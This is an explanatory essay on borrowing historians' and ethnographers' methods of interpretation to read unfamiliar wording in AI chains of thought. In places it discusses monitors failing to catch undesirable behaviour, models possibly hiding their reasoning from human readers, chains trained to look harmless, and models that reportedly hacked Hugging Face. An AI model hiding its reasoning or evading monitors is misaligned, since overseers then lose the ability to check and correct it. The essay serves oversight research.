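# Historians' methods for reconstructing alien worldviews as a guide to overseeing unfamiliar AI reasoning

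## Who reconstructs unfamiliar ways of thinking, and why AI overseers might learn from them

Intellectual historians, historians of mentalities and ethnographers study the thinking of people whose concepts differed from their own. Much of their work is finding out what the words of a seemingly foolish statement meant to the person who wrote it. In a well-known case from 1947, Thomas Kuhn, then a physics student at Harvard and later a historian of science, read Aristotle on motion and found what looked like many blunders, such as the claims that a stone falls because down is where it belongs and that empty space cannot exist. This puzzled Kuhn, because Aristotle had been an acute observer of animals and politics. Then Kuhn noticed that *kinesis*, the Greek word translated as "motion", covers every sort of change, including a stone falling, an acorn growing into an oak and a patient getting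 well. Aristotle also treated a thing's place as something like one of its qualities, so a stone reaching the ground completes a change much as the acorn does. Read this way, the statements about stones make sense together, though they are still wrong as mechanics.

Kuhn had recovered part of a conceptual scheme, the set of concepts through which a person, group or system sorts and explains the world. His first reading was marred by anachronism, because it read into Aristotle the questions of Newton's much later mechanics. He got past this through charity, the interpreter's assumption that the thinker is mostly right or at least mostly reasonable. The typical mistake with charity is over-reading, which means finding a doctrine or hidden meaning in what is only idiom, habit or noise.

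AI overseers, the people who must understand and judge what an AI model is doing and why, now face a similar reading problem. Much of their evidence is the model's chain of thought, the text it writes for itself while working towards an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended watching these texts for signs of an intent to misbehave, and warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Investigators already depend on these texts. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that studies AI systems, went through roughly 1,300 raw chains of thought after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, fears that a future investigator will open such a record and find that "it'll all just be numbers everywhere".

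OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. It examined two rough proxies for this difficulty: how much a model can do without writing a chain of thought, and how far it can control what the chain contains. A chain that looks like English but misleads anyone who reads it as English may give an overseer more trouble than total gibberish, which would at least be obvious.

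### The three traditions

Intellectual historians study the ideas of people who wrote them down, such as philosophers, lawyers and scientists. They read what those people wrote in context, alongside the other texts, debates, conventions and practices that gave it meaning. A sentence about liberty in a pamphlet of 1650 may be a reply to a pamphlet of 1649, and a reader who does not know the earlier one will probably miss the point. An interpretation succeeds when it explains what the author was doing in writing that sentence for those readers, using concepts the author had. In 1969 the Cambridge historian Quentin Skinner ruled out any account of what people meant that they could never have come to accept as correct.

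Historians of mentalities study the people who left no treatises, which is most people in the past. A mentality is a set of habits of thought and feeling that a group shares, often without anyone stating them. The approach developed among the French historians of the Annales school, beginning with Marc Bloch, who would confine a study to one place and period and ask how people there classified the world and dealt with it. Since hardly anyone writes down what everyone takes for granted, these historians rely on indirect evidence such as court records, rituals and jokes. Carlo Ginzburg used the trial records of Menocchio, a sixteenth-century Italian miller, to reconstruct his view of the cosmos. Robert Darnton started from a massacre of cats that printing workers in eighteenth-century Paris found hilarious, and explained the joke as an expression of anger at their masters' class. A reconstruction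 succeeds when scattered and puzzling records make sense together, including the parts that no participant thought to explain.

Ethnographers study living groups, usually by staying with them for months or years. They watch, take part, and talk to informants, members who explain the group to them. Informants can be mistaken, evasive or eager to please, so a careful ethnographer compares what people say with what they do. One common test of success is practical. Someone who understands a ceremony can tell what members would count as doing it wrong, and can often join in without giving offence. Unlike historians of dead societies, ethnographers can also go back and ask another question.

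### How a language model comes to reason in text

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the computation. Between input and output, it computes many numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

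A model can carry out only a limited number of computational steps in one pass through its layers, a limit researchers call depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model gets past this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back as input for the next step. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, which is why people can learn something from reading it. It is also incomplete, because the work a model does within a single pass isn't written down.

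In September 2026, a public dispute arose over how much reasoning a model can do in a single pass. According to a press report, OpenAI's new model, Astra, used "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that could do little in one step. Hashim takes this to suggest that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. That seems fair, but the figure only limits how much reasoning Astra can leave unwritten. OpenAI's own documentation, which Eadicicco summarises, showed that the company's chain-of-thought monitors were less likely to catch undesirable behaviour in Astra than in older models, and that Astra could do more tasks without a chain of thought.

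Developers make such models in stages. They first train a model on a huge stock of human text. Then they apply reinforcement learning, training that makes a model's rewarded behaviour more likely. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates to mid-2023 the first results that gave OpenAI confidence it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. When a problem has a checkable solution, the reward often depends on the final answer alone. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set out the simplest version. Given a prompt *x*, the model writes a chain of thought *z* and then an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the correct one, *y*, and 0 otherwise. Training pushes up the probability of the correct answer, averaged over many problems:

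$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum runs over every chain the model might write. Each chain contributes the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the probability that the correct answer then follows. No term measures legibility, or how well an outside reader can follow the reasoning. A clear derivation and a page of private shorthand get the same reward if both end in the right answer. This leaves room for language drift, in which a model moves away from ordinary human usage during training.

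### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

The most visible kind is an ordinary word used in a shifted sense. Mild cases resemble office jargon. Sullivan and Koller give a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. They also show a small model, trained on school arithmetic, that wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming it. Anyone who took the phrase literally would look for a price that isn't in the problem.

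Larger models provide harder cases. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for safety, has read many chains of thought from advanced models. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find it ever harder to understand AI"), reports Schoen's observation that "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became far more frequent as training went on. Schoen estimated that about a third of the uses were close to the English sense and the rest were too vague to pin down. This is one experienced reader's impression, and the vague uses may have had meanings that Schoen didn't find. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) describes a study by the start-up Emergence in which agents running on several companies' models developed shorthand and new word meanings in their messages to each other, until people could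 not understand up to half of the messages.

A model may also use a concept that no existing word captures. Researchers look for such concepts in the model's activations, as patterns of numbers that recur across many inputs, and usually name each pattern after what those inputs have in common. Sometimes the inputs share nothing that a person can name, although the pattern still affects what the model does. Sometimes specialists need teaching before they can recognize the concept, as with the chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero. The researcher may have to coin a new word for such a concept.

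Finally, a result can be correct even if nobody understands how it was reached. A proof checker, a program that verifies every inference in a formal proof, can certify a proof whose main idea no person has grasped. This could happen with any long machine-made argument, including the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis of November 2026. An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs nothing beyond the certificate. But most of what overseers judge comes without one, and a correct answer to one problem is little evidence of how the same procedure will behave in the future.

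### Proposals to borrow from the humanities

Several scholars have suggested that the humanities could help people understand language models. The most developed case comes from linguistic anthropology, the study of language as part of culture. In *Toward cultural interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2025) propose a joint field in which anthropologists describe the cultural conventions in a model's language while computer scientists look for the internal representations behind them. They demonstrate the anthropologists' part on one transcript, the 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. Sydney told Roose it loved him, which he said came "out of nowhere".

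Jones and colleagues reply that it did not, and they argue this without appealing to inner states on either side. Roose had spent much of the conversation professing friendship and asking for secrets. Sydney introduced the declaration with "Can I tell you a secret?", a standard way in English to get permission to change the subject. It then repeated Roose's phrases with small changes, as people do both in love and in quarrels. When Roose accused it of "love-bombing", it coined "love-learning" in reply. What engineers had called a hallucination fits the conventions of the conversation quite well.

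This interpretation is good and shows how context can help make sense of an apparently senseless output, but it is weak evidence that the method would work for oversight. Jones and colleagues did not inspect any activations, and they concede that their explanations of the output remain conjectural without such access. They did not test whether other readers would reach the same account, or whether it predicts anything Sydney would do next. The transcript is also a conversation with a person, and it follows conventions that any speaker of American English already knows. The method relies heavily on those conventions, so it would be harder to apply to a chain of thought that has drifted from them.

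*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating generative AI using ideas from hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation. The central procedure of hermeneutics is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader interprets a line of a poem in light of the whole, revises their view of the whole in light of the line, and repeats the process. The paper argues that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, should run over several exchanges instead of scoring one reply, include the people who use the model, and measure the cultural setting as well as the output. It bases this proposal on the claims that meaning depends on context, that several valid interpretations can coexist, and that interpretations naturally conflict.

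The paper argues for a position and reports no test of its own. Its claim that different interpretations can coexist suits its examples, which are poems, letters and conversations, better than it suits oversight. Two critics can disagree about a novel indefinitely, but if two overseers disagree about whether a model meant to delete a customer's files, at least one of them is probably wrong, and it matters which. The advice to move between part and whole applies more easily to oversight, since an odd sentence in a chain of thought may make sense only when read with the rest of the chain, or with a hundred other chains.

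*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, gives three reasons why an advanced system's concepts might differ from human ones. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people use the ones that suit their needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful for hard tasks. Or the world may be very unlike the picture that human concepts give of it. The essay addresses where historians' methods would be needed, but it does not propose borrowing them and reports no tests.

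These pressures would affect some concepts more than others. According to the essay, concepts of everyday objects will probably stay recognisable, because there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use. The essay argues that alien concepts are very likely in mathematics and fundamental physics, where human beings keep replacing their own, and that specialised activities are also likely to produce new ones, as chess produced the concept of a pawn. Modern readers of Aristotle likewise have far less trouble with his animals than with his *kinesis*. Limited computing power could counter these pressures, since a system might keep a cruder concept rather than use quantum mechanics to work out where a cannonball will land. According to the essay, this will probably matter less as systems advance.

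The essay also lists the conditions for learning someone's concepts by asking: the other party must be honest, have a language, and share the questioner's view of what exists, at least in outline. When conversation fails, people attribute beliefs based on behaviour, as they do with dogs, and much stays ambiguous. Interpretability might let people look directly inside an AI, but the essay leaves open whether that idea is coherent.

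None of these works tested a trained interpreter. No study has come to light in which historians or ethnographers read model transcripts and had their readings scored against what the model had done. The closest, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), tested general readers. It showed 80 native English speakers with university degrees chains of thought that two open models had written for school arithmetic problems. To establish which sentences influenced a later one, the researchers had first deleted an earlier sentence, kept the others, had the model regenerate the later sentence, and checked whether its meaning changed. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the one whose removal changed the later sentence's meaning.

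The participants averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best of them scored 48%. A scientific background, a higher degree and familiarity with such texts made no significant difference. Agreement among participants was also a weak guide to the right answer. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time. The model mattered more than the reader, with scores of 38% on DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on Qwen-3.

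One question shows why people did badly. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence reads "Each sprint is 60 meters." The obvious candidate for what led to it is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model wrote something else when that filler was removed. The example also shows a weakness in the measure. Removing the filler changed what the model wrote next, but that need not mean it changed how the model reached its answer, and both models solved all these problems anyway. The experiment is strong evidence against reading a chain of thought as a story in which each sentence leads to the next, but weaker evidence about whether a reader could spot a plan to cheat. Levy and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat such text as an artifact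 to investigate. Historians already treat documents that way, but it is unknown whether their training would have raised the scores.

### How a model differs from a past person

Aristotle and his modern readers have similar bodies and learned to speak as children among adults, but a model has no such body or upbringing. It did learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so its use of language starts from human usage, and its training text may well include the histories and ethnographies themselves. People can also experiment on a model, whereas historians can't rerun Menocchio's trial with one question left out. They can delete a sentence and run the model again, ask it the same question a thousand times, or compare one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one moment in its training, with the next. Training can also change the record that overseers read, whereas Kuhn's reading of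 Aristotle did not change what Aristotle wrote. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its own chain of thought, and if developers reward chains that look harmless, later chains may look harmless whatever the model is doing.

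## Deciding whether a strange passage means anything

An overseer who finds "vantage illusions parted illusions" in a chain of thought has to decide whether the phrase means anything. Robert Darnton, the historian who wrote *The Great Cat Massacre*, recommended starting from the strange passages in historical sources. But the anthropologist Roger Keesing warned that people who go looking for strangeness tend to find philosophies that nobody held.

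### Darnton's cats

Darnton (1984), in *The Great Cat Massacre and Other Episodes in French Cultural History*, argued that a joke, proverb or ritual that baffles modern readers is a good entry point into a foreign way of thinking. A joke depends on things its audience takes for granted. A reader who knows that people laughed but can't see why has learned that they are missing some of those things.

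His best-known example is the cat massacre of around 1740 at a printing shop in the rue Saint-Séverin in Paris. Two apprentices, Jérôme and Léveillé, were overworked and underfed, and howling cats kept them awake. Léveillé began howling too, until the neighbourhood suspected witchcraft and the master told the boys to get rid of the cats. They were told to spare *la grise*, the favourite of the master's wife, but they killed her first. Then they and the journeymen, trained printers who worked for wages, went after every cat they could find, gave the half-dead ones a mock trial and hanged them. The master's wife screamed, the master complained about the lost work, and the printers were delighted. Léveillé later re-enacted the scene several times in the shop, and the printers laughed again.

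Darnton explains the laughter through what the printers could have associated with cats. They already resented their masters, because the number of master printers in Paris had fallen from 83 to 36 while the number of journeymen stayed near 340, so hardly any journeymen could hope to become masters. French folklore linked cats with witches, and maiming a cat was a standard way to break a witch's power, so clubbing *la grise* treated the mistress as a witch. Killing a cat was also thought to bring bad luck on its owner's house. *Chatte* was sexual slang, as "pussy" is in English, and there are hints in the story that the mistress was sleeping with a young priest. That would have made her husband a cuckold, and crowds mocked cuckolds with a charivari, a noisy procession in which people sometimes tormented a cat to make it howl. The printers also had a model for the trial in the mock court they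 held every November. On this reading, the workers insulted the master and his wife in a way he could hardly punish, because he had ordered the hunt himself.

Some of these links have better support than others. Nicolas Contat, the Jérôme of the story, writes of a "sabbath" and a spell, and explains that the workers hate cats because the masters love them. He only hints at the affair, and Darnton infers the charivari from that hint. Most of the cat lore comes from folklorists who collected it more than a century later, and Darnton admits that nobody can know what these particular men heard in a cat's howl. Contat is also the only witness, and he wrote his partly fictional memoir about twenty years after the events.

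The French historian Roger Chartier attacked the interpretation in a 1985 review in the *Journal of Modern History*. He objected that Darnton had read the massacre as if he had watched it, when he had only a text with its own literary conventions. Chartier also thought that Darnton used the word "symbol" too loosely. He cited Antoine Furetière's dictionary of 1690, which defines a symbol as a natural thing that represents a moral one, as a lion represents courage. A cat that stands for witchcraft, a household and a wife's body all at once does not fit that definition well. Chartier also doubted that French people of every rank had shared a single system of symbols.

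Darnton replied in the same journal in 1986. He argued that symbols in ordinary life carry several meanings at once, as anthropologists had found in many societies, and that a learned lexicographer was a poor guide to the minds of printing workers. He had already conceded much of Chartier's first objection in the book, where he asks readers to treat the story as Contat's version of what happened.

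The reply makes the interpretation more plausible but also harder to refute. If a cat can mean five things, an interpreter will nearly always find one that fits. It would help to test the interpretation on a second case by predicting who laughs in another shop, with another cat. Historians rarely have a second case, but overseers often have thousands of reasoning chains in which the same odd word occurs.

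### Keesing's warning

Keesing (1989), in *Exotic Readings of Cultural Texts*, tells of a colleague who set out to describe how a non-Western people talk about directions in space. Halfway through, the colleague decided that the people's system was basically the same as ours, and never finished the paper. Keesing thought this was typical. In his view, anthropologists get published for showing how different other people are, so they pick out their strangest material and give it the strangest available reading, often with an imperfect grasp of the language.

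Keesing's main example is *mana*, a word found across much of the Pacific, which anthropologists had long explained as an invisible spiritual power. In the languages of Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, the basic form is a verb that means roughly "be effective" or "come true". A suffix turns it into an abstract noun, much as English turns "hot" into "hotness". Keesing had mistranslated the verb as a noun himself, and noticed only when he went back to his original tapes. His 1985 essay on the subject, which appeared in French as *Métaphores conventionnelles et métaphysiques anthropologiques* (1996), uses a prayer to illustrate the mistake. A Melanesian asks an ancestor to "*mana* for me", the anthropologist translates this as "give me *mana*", and the reader wrongly concludes that *mana* is a substance.

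Informants could have corrected this. Keesing quotes Raymond Firth, who "hammered away" at people on the island of Tikopia to learn what *manu*, the local form of *mana*, was apart from the crops and fish that were evidence of it. They kept insisting that the crops and fish were *manu*.

The same essay describes how Rodney Needham re-examined reports of headhunting in Southeast Asia. Early ethnographers had recorded that taking heads was supposed to make the crops grow. They wanted a cause to connect the two, so they supplied a "soul-substance" in the head, which they described in terms from physics such as "fluid" and "energy". Most of the headhunters had no such idea. An overseer could make the same mistake by noticing that the word "illusions" often appears shortly before a model cheats and deciding that it must be the model's word for deception.

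Keesing accepted that people sometimes hold exotic beliefs. In parts of Polynesia, for example, they did come to treat *mana* as something a person could have more or less of. But an interpreter needs local evidence of such a belief, and an idiom alone isn't enough, since English speakers say that the sun rises without meaning that it moves around the earth.

A historian can follow both Darnton's rule, which is about where to look, and Keesing's warning, which is about what to conclude. An overseer has less reason to trust Darnton's rule. People repeat a proverb or a joke because other people understand it, so a baffling one probably meant something to somebody. But a word can spread through a model's chains of thought because chains containing it happened to receive rewards.

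Both scholars also insisted on getting the text right. Darnton mocks the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm for reading Little Red Riding Hood's red hood as a symbol of menstruation, because the French peasants' versions of the tale have no red hood. Overseers risk interpreting details that aren't in the original whenever they read a summary of a chain of thought instead of the chain itself. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Apollo's Bronson Schoen jokes that a model's complaint about an annoying challenge gets summarized as excitement.

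### Six causes of strange chains of thought

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) gives the most useful list of explanations. There are six, and several could be true at once.

Odd words might belong to a new and more efficient language. A model might start using a word such as "watchers" in a slightly special sense, to mean people who may be reading its chain of thought, and over time more words would shift and connect with each other. Or the words might be spandrels, evolutionary biologists' term for by-products with no function of their own. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely, including a verbal slip that happened to follow good reasoning.

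A third possibility is context refresh. What a model has just written strongly influences what it writes next, so filler might help it get out of a rut. In one chain, OpenAI's model o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote that it was going insane, and then stepped back and answered. The remaining explanations are deliberate obfuscation, in which the model hides its reasoning from human readers; natural drift, in which the language changes without getting better or worse for the task; and conflicting shards, in which two learned routines become active together and produce a muddle, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

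Each explanation comes with predictions, though they are not equally precise.

| Proposed cause | If someone removes the odd words | Other things to expect |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | Performance falls a great deal | Word frequencies follow the pattern of human languages |
| Spandrels | Performance falls slightly or not at all | Inside the model, the words have unusually little effect on the rest of the chain |
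| Context refresh | Performance falls somewhat, at least when the model gets several attempts | The words come in large blocks, and are rarer in models that can use tools |
| Deliberate obfuscation | No prediction | The words are commoner when a person is likely to check the chain |
| Natural drift | No direct prediction | Developers can penalise non-human language in training at no cost to performance |
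| Conflicting shards | No prediction | The words appear on unusual questions, and do not increase greatly over training |

The frequency pattern in the first row is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law. If $r$ is a word's rank in order of frequency, so that the commonest word has rank 1, its frequency is roughly

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{(r+b)^a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the text. A failure to fit this curve would count against the new-language explanation. A good fit would show very little. The psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957 that random typing on a keyboard with a space bar produces a similar curve, and a chain that is mostly English would fit it anyway.

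The available figures count against the theory that models use strange words to hide their reasoning deliberately. 1a3orn reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's chains of thought as in normal human text when the model was solving dull science puzzles, and 6,943 times as frequent on alignment puzzles, where it had more reason to expect a suspicious reader. If o3 were using the word to hide its reasoning, we would expect it to appear more often on the alignment puzzles. However, this is only one word, and a model could in principle hide things everywhere.

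Conflicting shards can hardly be the main cause either, because the odd words became much more common during training. Schoen's team found that they started out about as rare as in web text from 2017, before prose written by language models was widespread online. The objection to natural drift is smaller. DeepSeek found that rewarding its R1 model for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance, so straying from ordinary usage may bring some benefit. But that result concerns mixing languages, so it is only indirect evidence about odd English words.

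The spandrel explanation has some support from Meta, which noted in a report on a coding model that gibberish usually declines early in reinforcement learning because it lowers rewards, but can increase later when some successful attempts happen to contain it. 1a3orn suggests that odd words might begin by accident, persist because they break up repetitive thinking, and eventually serve a function in the reasoning. Schoen similarly guesses that the model repeats certain words for whatever reason and sometimes comes to use them.

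### How often the words make sense

In the same interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen offered an informal guess that the model uses the terms in ways that "make a lot of sense" a third of the time, and that two thirds of the time they don't seem to. When the host asked about the sensible third, Schoen replied that those were the cases closest to English usage, and mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to see. Readers recognise sense where it resembles what they already know, so the figure measures how often an expert English reader can follow the words.

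Some of the words seem far easier to interpret than others. "Let's craft" tends to appear when the model has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer, and this has held across several generations of models. In more recent chains of thought, "gloom" appears when the model has no solution. "Illusions" is harder to interpret because, although it sometimes refers to giving a false impression, as in having illusions of passing a test, Schoen has also seen "disclaim illusions" with no context to explain it. Still, he has never seen the word used for something wholly unrelated, such as a truck. His team first hoped to write a dictionary but gave up because the meanings depended so much on context. The meanings also shift during training, so researchers need to compare checkpoints.

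The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, supposed that developers were penalising long chains and so forcing the models into shorthand. Schoen doubted that this fully explained the strange wording, because in the same chains the models copy out entire questions word for word and repeat "illusions" over and over, apparently without much pressure to be brief. He thought it more likely that nothing in training pushed the words back towards standard English. This explanation fits private notes better than a code, and Schoen compares the chains to the notes on his phone.

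### Difficult English and unfamiliar concepts

A passage can also be hard to read without containing any unfamiliar concept. "Calendar it" slows a reader down for a moment, but it only means "put it in your calendar". Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured this sort of difficulty in nine recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI and in five smaller open ones. They collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 school essays, and counted constructions that earlier experiments had found hard for human readers:

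- object relative clauses, especially without "that", as in "the house the contractors built";
- nouns used as verbs, like "calendar";
- verbs that normally need a living subject but have a lifeless one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail";
- stacks of three or more nouns, such as "error-message string literals";
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically, such as a subject and its verb;
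- unusual sequences of words, including pairs that never occur in a large collection of ordinary text.

To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. Translation programs tend to produce common phrasing, so the result should have about the same meaning in plainer words. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model had used it when a more ordinary one was available. The researchers also compared the models with people, using film subtitles for conversation, the question-and-answer site StackExchange for coding, and 2,934 highly rated student essays.

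All nine recent models used more inanimate subjects and rarer word sequences than people did. Most also used longer distances between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" in conversation. Round-trip translation reduced most of the difficult features in conversation and coding, with smaller effects in essays. It made little difference to the older Llama models' text, so the drop isn't just a general effect of translation. In the Olmo family, which has public versions from several stages of training, the effects grew from the base model to the instruction-following model to the reasoning model. But the trend can reverse, as it did when Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons.

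In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, and penalized some versions for length. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct description, for instance with or without an optional "that". With no penalty, and nothing keeping the model close to its original behavior, the share of short descriptions ranged from 0% to 100% across training runs. With any penalty, the model dropped "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people vary with the context. The preference for shorter wording spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only when nothing kept the model close to its original behavior. So a length penalty can make a model's English less human, although an experiment on a small model writing simple sentences can't show that this is what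 happened to the large ones.

The study is of limited use to an overseer because it covers only the replies that models write for users, not their chains of thought, which may be much stranger. It also measures constructions known to be difficult, without asking anyone to read the text. The round trip works only if translation preserves the meaning. If a model did use an unfamiliar concept, the translation program would probably replace it with the nearest familiar one, and the change would be counted as a difference in style.

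Still, the results are a good reason to try paraphrasing a passage before looking for a new concept in it. Claude Opus 5 wrote four times in one conversation that tests had been "verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, so they can paraphrase this in full: the tests fail on the old code, as they should. If several informed readers paraphrase a passage differently, or each paraphrase leaves out something that the rest of the reasoning relies on, the difficulty may lie in an unfamiliar concept rather than in the wording.

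### Checks for an overseer

When a paraphrase fails, four checks can help, and it makes sense to do the easiest ones first. Each has some basis in the work above, but the sequence as a whole is untested.

The first step is to compare the word's frequency with its frequency in ordinary text of a similar kind, since philosophers write "illusions" more often than plumbers do. The comparison should cover more than one task, as 1a3orn did with "marinade". A high ratio means only that the word deserves attention. "Marinade" is rare outside cookery, so even modest use in a chain of thought about physics will produce a very high ratio.

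The next step is to collect many occurrences of the word and see whether it appears in consistent contexts. "Let's craft" passes this test because it comes at a particular point in the work. In one batch of o3's chains, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" were in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". That is consistent too, but it looks more like a verbal tic than a word that combines freely with others. A reader who thinks he knows what the word means can test this by using half of the examples to predict what comes before and after the word in the other half. Darnton couldn't test his interpretation of the cat massacre this way because he had no second case.

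The third check, which needs access to the model, is to remove the word, let the model continue, and see whether its answers get worse. A drop in accuracy does not prove that the word carried meaning. The model learned to reason with these words present, so a chain without them is unfamiliar input, which can itself lower accuracy. Jozdien, who was then finishing a paper on illegible chains, raised this problem in a comment on 1a3orn's post. He expected removing the words to do some harm, though not much, even if their meanings played no part in the reasoning, because they might still give the model extra steps of computation. Levy and colleagues' runner problem had already shown that deleting plain filler can change what a model writes next.

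A control makes the result easier to interpret. Let $A_w$ be the accuracy after removing the odd words, and $A_c$ the accuracy after removing the same number of ordinary words that look equally dispensable. The useful quantity is

$$D = A_c - A_w$$

Suppose accuracy is 80% with the chain intact, 70% with the odd words removed and 72% with ordinary words removed instead. Only two points of the ten-point loss are then specific to the odd words. Even this control is imperfect, because removing words the model uses often may make the chain more unusual for it than removing a few ordinary ones.

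Substitution can test meaning more directly. The overseer can replace the odd word with another of the model's odd words, so that the chain still looks much as it usually does. If "vantage" works as well as "marinade", the choice of word probably doesn't matter, although the presence of an odd word might. He can then try his own plain-English translation and, in a separate run, a translation that means something different. If he has understood the word, his translation should leave the answers roughly as they were, and the other should change them in a way he can predict beforehand.

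These trials need many repetitions. One user put o3's odd words into a request for a sudoku and found that the model ignored them but commented on random words such as "glitch". When someone else tried the same request, the difference was much less clear. If neither translation affects the answers, the overseer has no evidence for his reading and should leave the word untranslated in his report.

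## Working out what a word means from how it is used

Even when the checks suggest that an odd word means something, the overseer still has to find out what. Historians of ideas have this trouble mostly with words that look familiar, such as "liberty" and "virtue", because readers rarely stop to ask what they mean. Quentin Skinner asks what a writer was doing with a word in a particular debate. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck followed words and concepts over long periods to see when a word came to express a concept and when it stopped doing so. An OpenAI study does something similar with four words in a model's chains of thought.

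### Skinner's question

Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, criticized two ways historians interpreted classic texts. Some read a text on its own, as if it held timeless answers to timeless questions. Others explained it by the society its author lived in. Skinner thought neither approach could recover how the author had meant what he said.

Skinner took his alternative from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people do things by speaking. In *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts* (2002), Skinner gives the example of a policeman who sees a skater on a pond and says that the ice over there is very thin. Anyone who knows English can work out what the words mean, but to understand the episode one also has to see that the policeman is warning the skater. Austin called this the illocutionary force of the utterance, and Skinner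 wants historians to recover it. The remark may also frighten or annoy the skater, and Austin called such effects perlocutionary.

The historian first establishes what the words meant at the time, then works out the range of things a writer could have been doing with them on that occasion, given the conventions that readers would have recognised. The historian then narrows that range by comparing the text with others in the debate. Åsard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, reports Skinner's example of Machiavelli's advice in *The Prince* that princes must learn when not to be virtuous. The sentence is easy to understand, but it could be a commonplace, a joke or a provocation. Advice-books for princes were an established genre with firm moral conventions, which Machiavelli was deliberately attacking. Rereading *The Prince* will not reveal this, because the evidence is in the other advice-books.

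Skinner's rule also stops historians from concluding that an author meant something he could never have accepted as a correct description of what he meant. The author need not have given the description himself, but it has to use concepts that he had or could have grasped. Machiavelli could have accepted that he was attacking the advice-books, but not that he was laying the foundation for Marx, which historians have credited him with doing.

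### Objections and replies

Scholars are still arguing about Skinner's 1969 essay. *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas and beyond* (Blau, 2026), a British Academy volume for the essay's fiftieth anniversary, collects thirteen chapters that criticise or extend it, followed by a rejoinder from Skinner. Rochana Bajpai argues for a textualist approach to constitutional and parliamentary debates, and Humeira Iqtidar tests Skinner's ideas on the Islamic tradition. Two other chapters involve computers, including one by Jacqueline Basu and Alison McQueen on Hobbes.

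In the 2002 essay, Skinner rejected the view, which many earlier critics had attributed to him, that a text means whatever its author intended. He argued that a text can say things its author did not intend, and that it would be amazing if an author had planned every implication that an ingenious reader can find. He asked what the author was doing in writing the text, and accepted that historians may recover only a small fraction of what Plato was doing in the *Republic*. Mikko Tolonen (2026), who co-wrote the Blau volume's chapter on computational methods, argues in an essay on David Hume that historians can never fully recover intention without direct testimony, and that they should also study what later readers made of a text.

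Another critic, Keith Graham, objected that people can warn someone without intending to. Skinner answered by separating the force of an utterance, which depends mainly on its meaning and circumstances, from the act, which depends on the speaker's intention. Overseers could use this distinction to judge from the words and the setting whether a model's sentence has the force of a threat, without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

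Bevir (2000), in *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation*, argues that studying context is a useful rule of thumb but is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. In Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs". The audience starts with the wrong idea of what she means by those words, but works out on the spot that she means an arrangement of epithets. Bevir concludes that historians should judge an interpretation as they would a mathematical proof, without asking how its author arrived at it.

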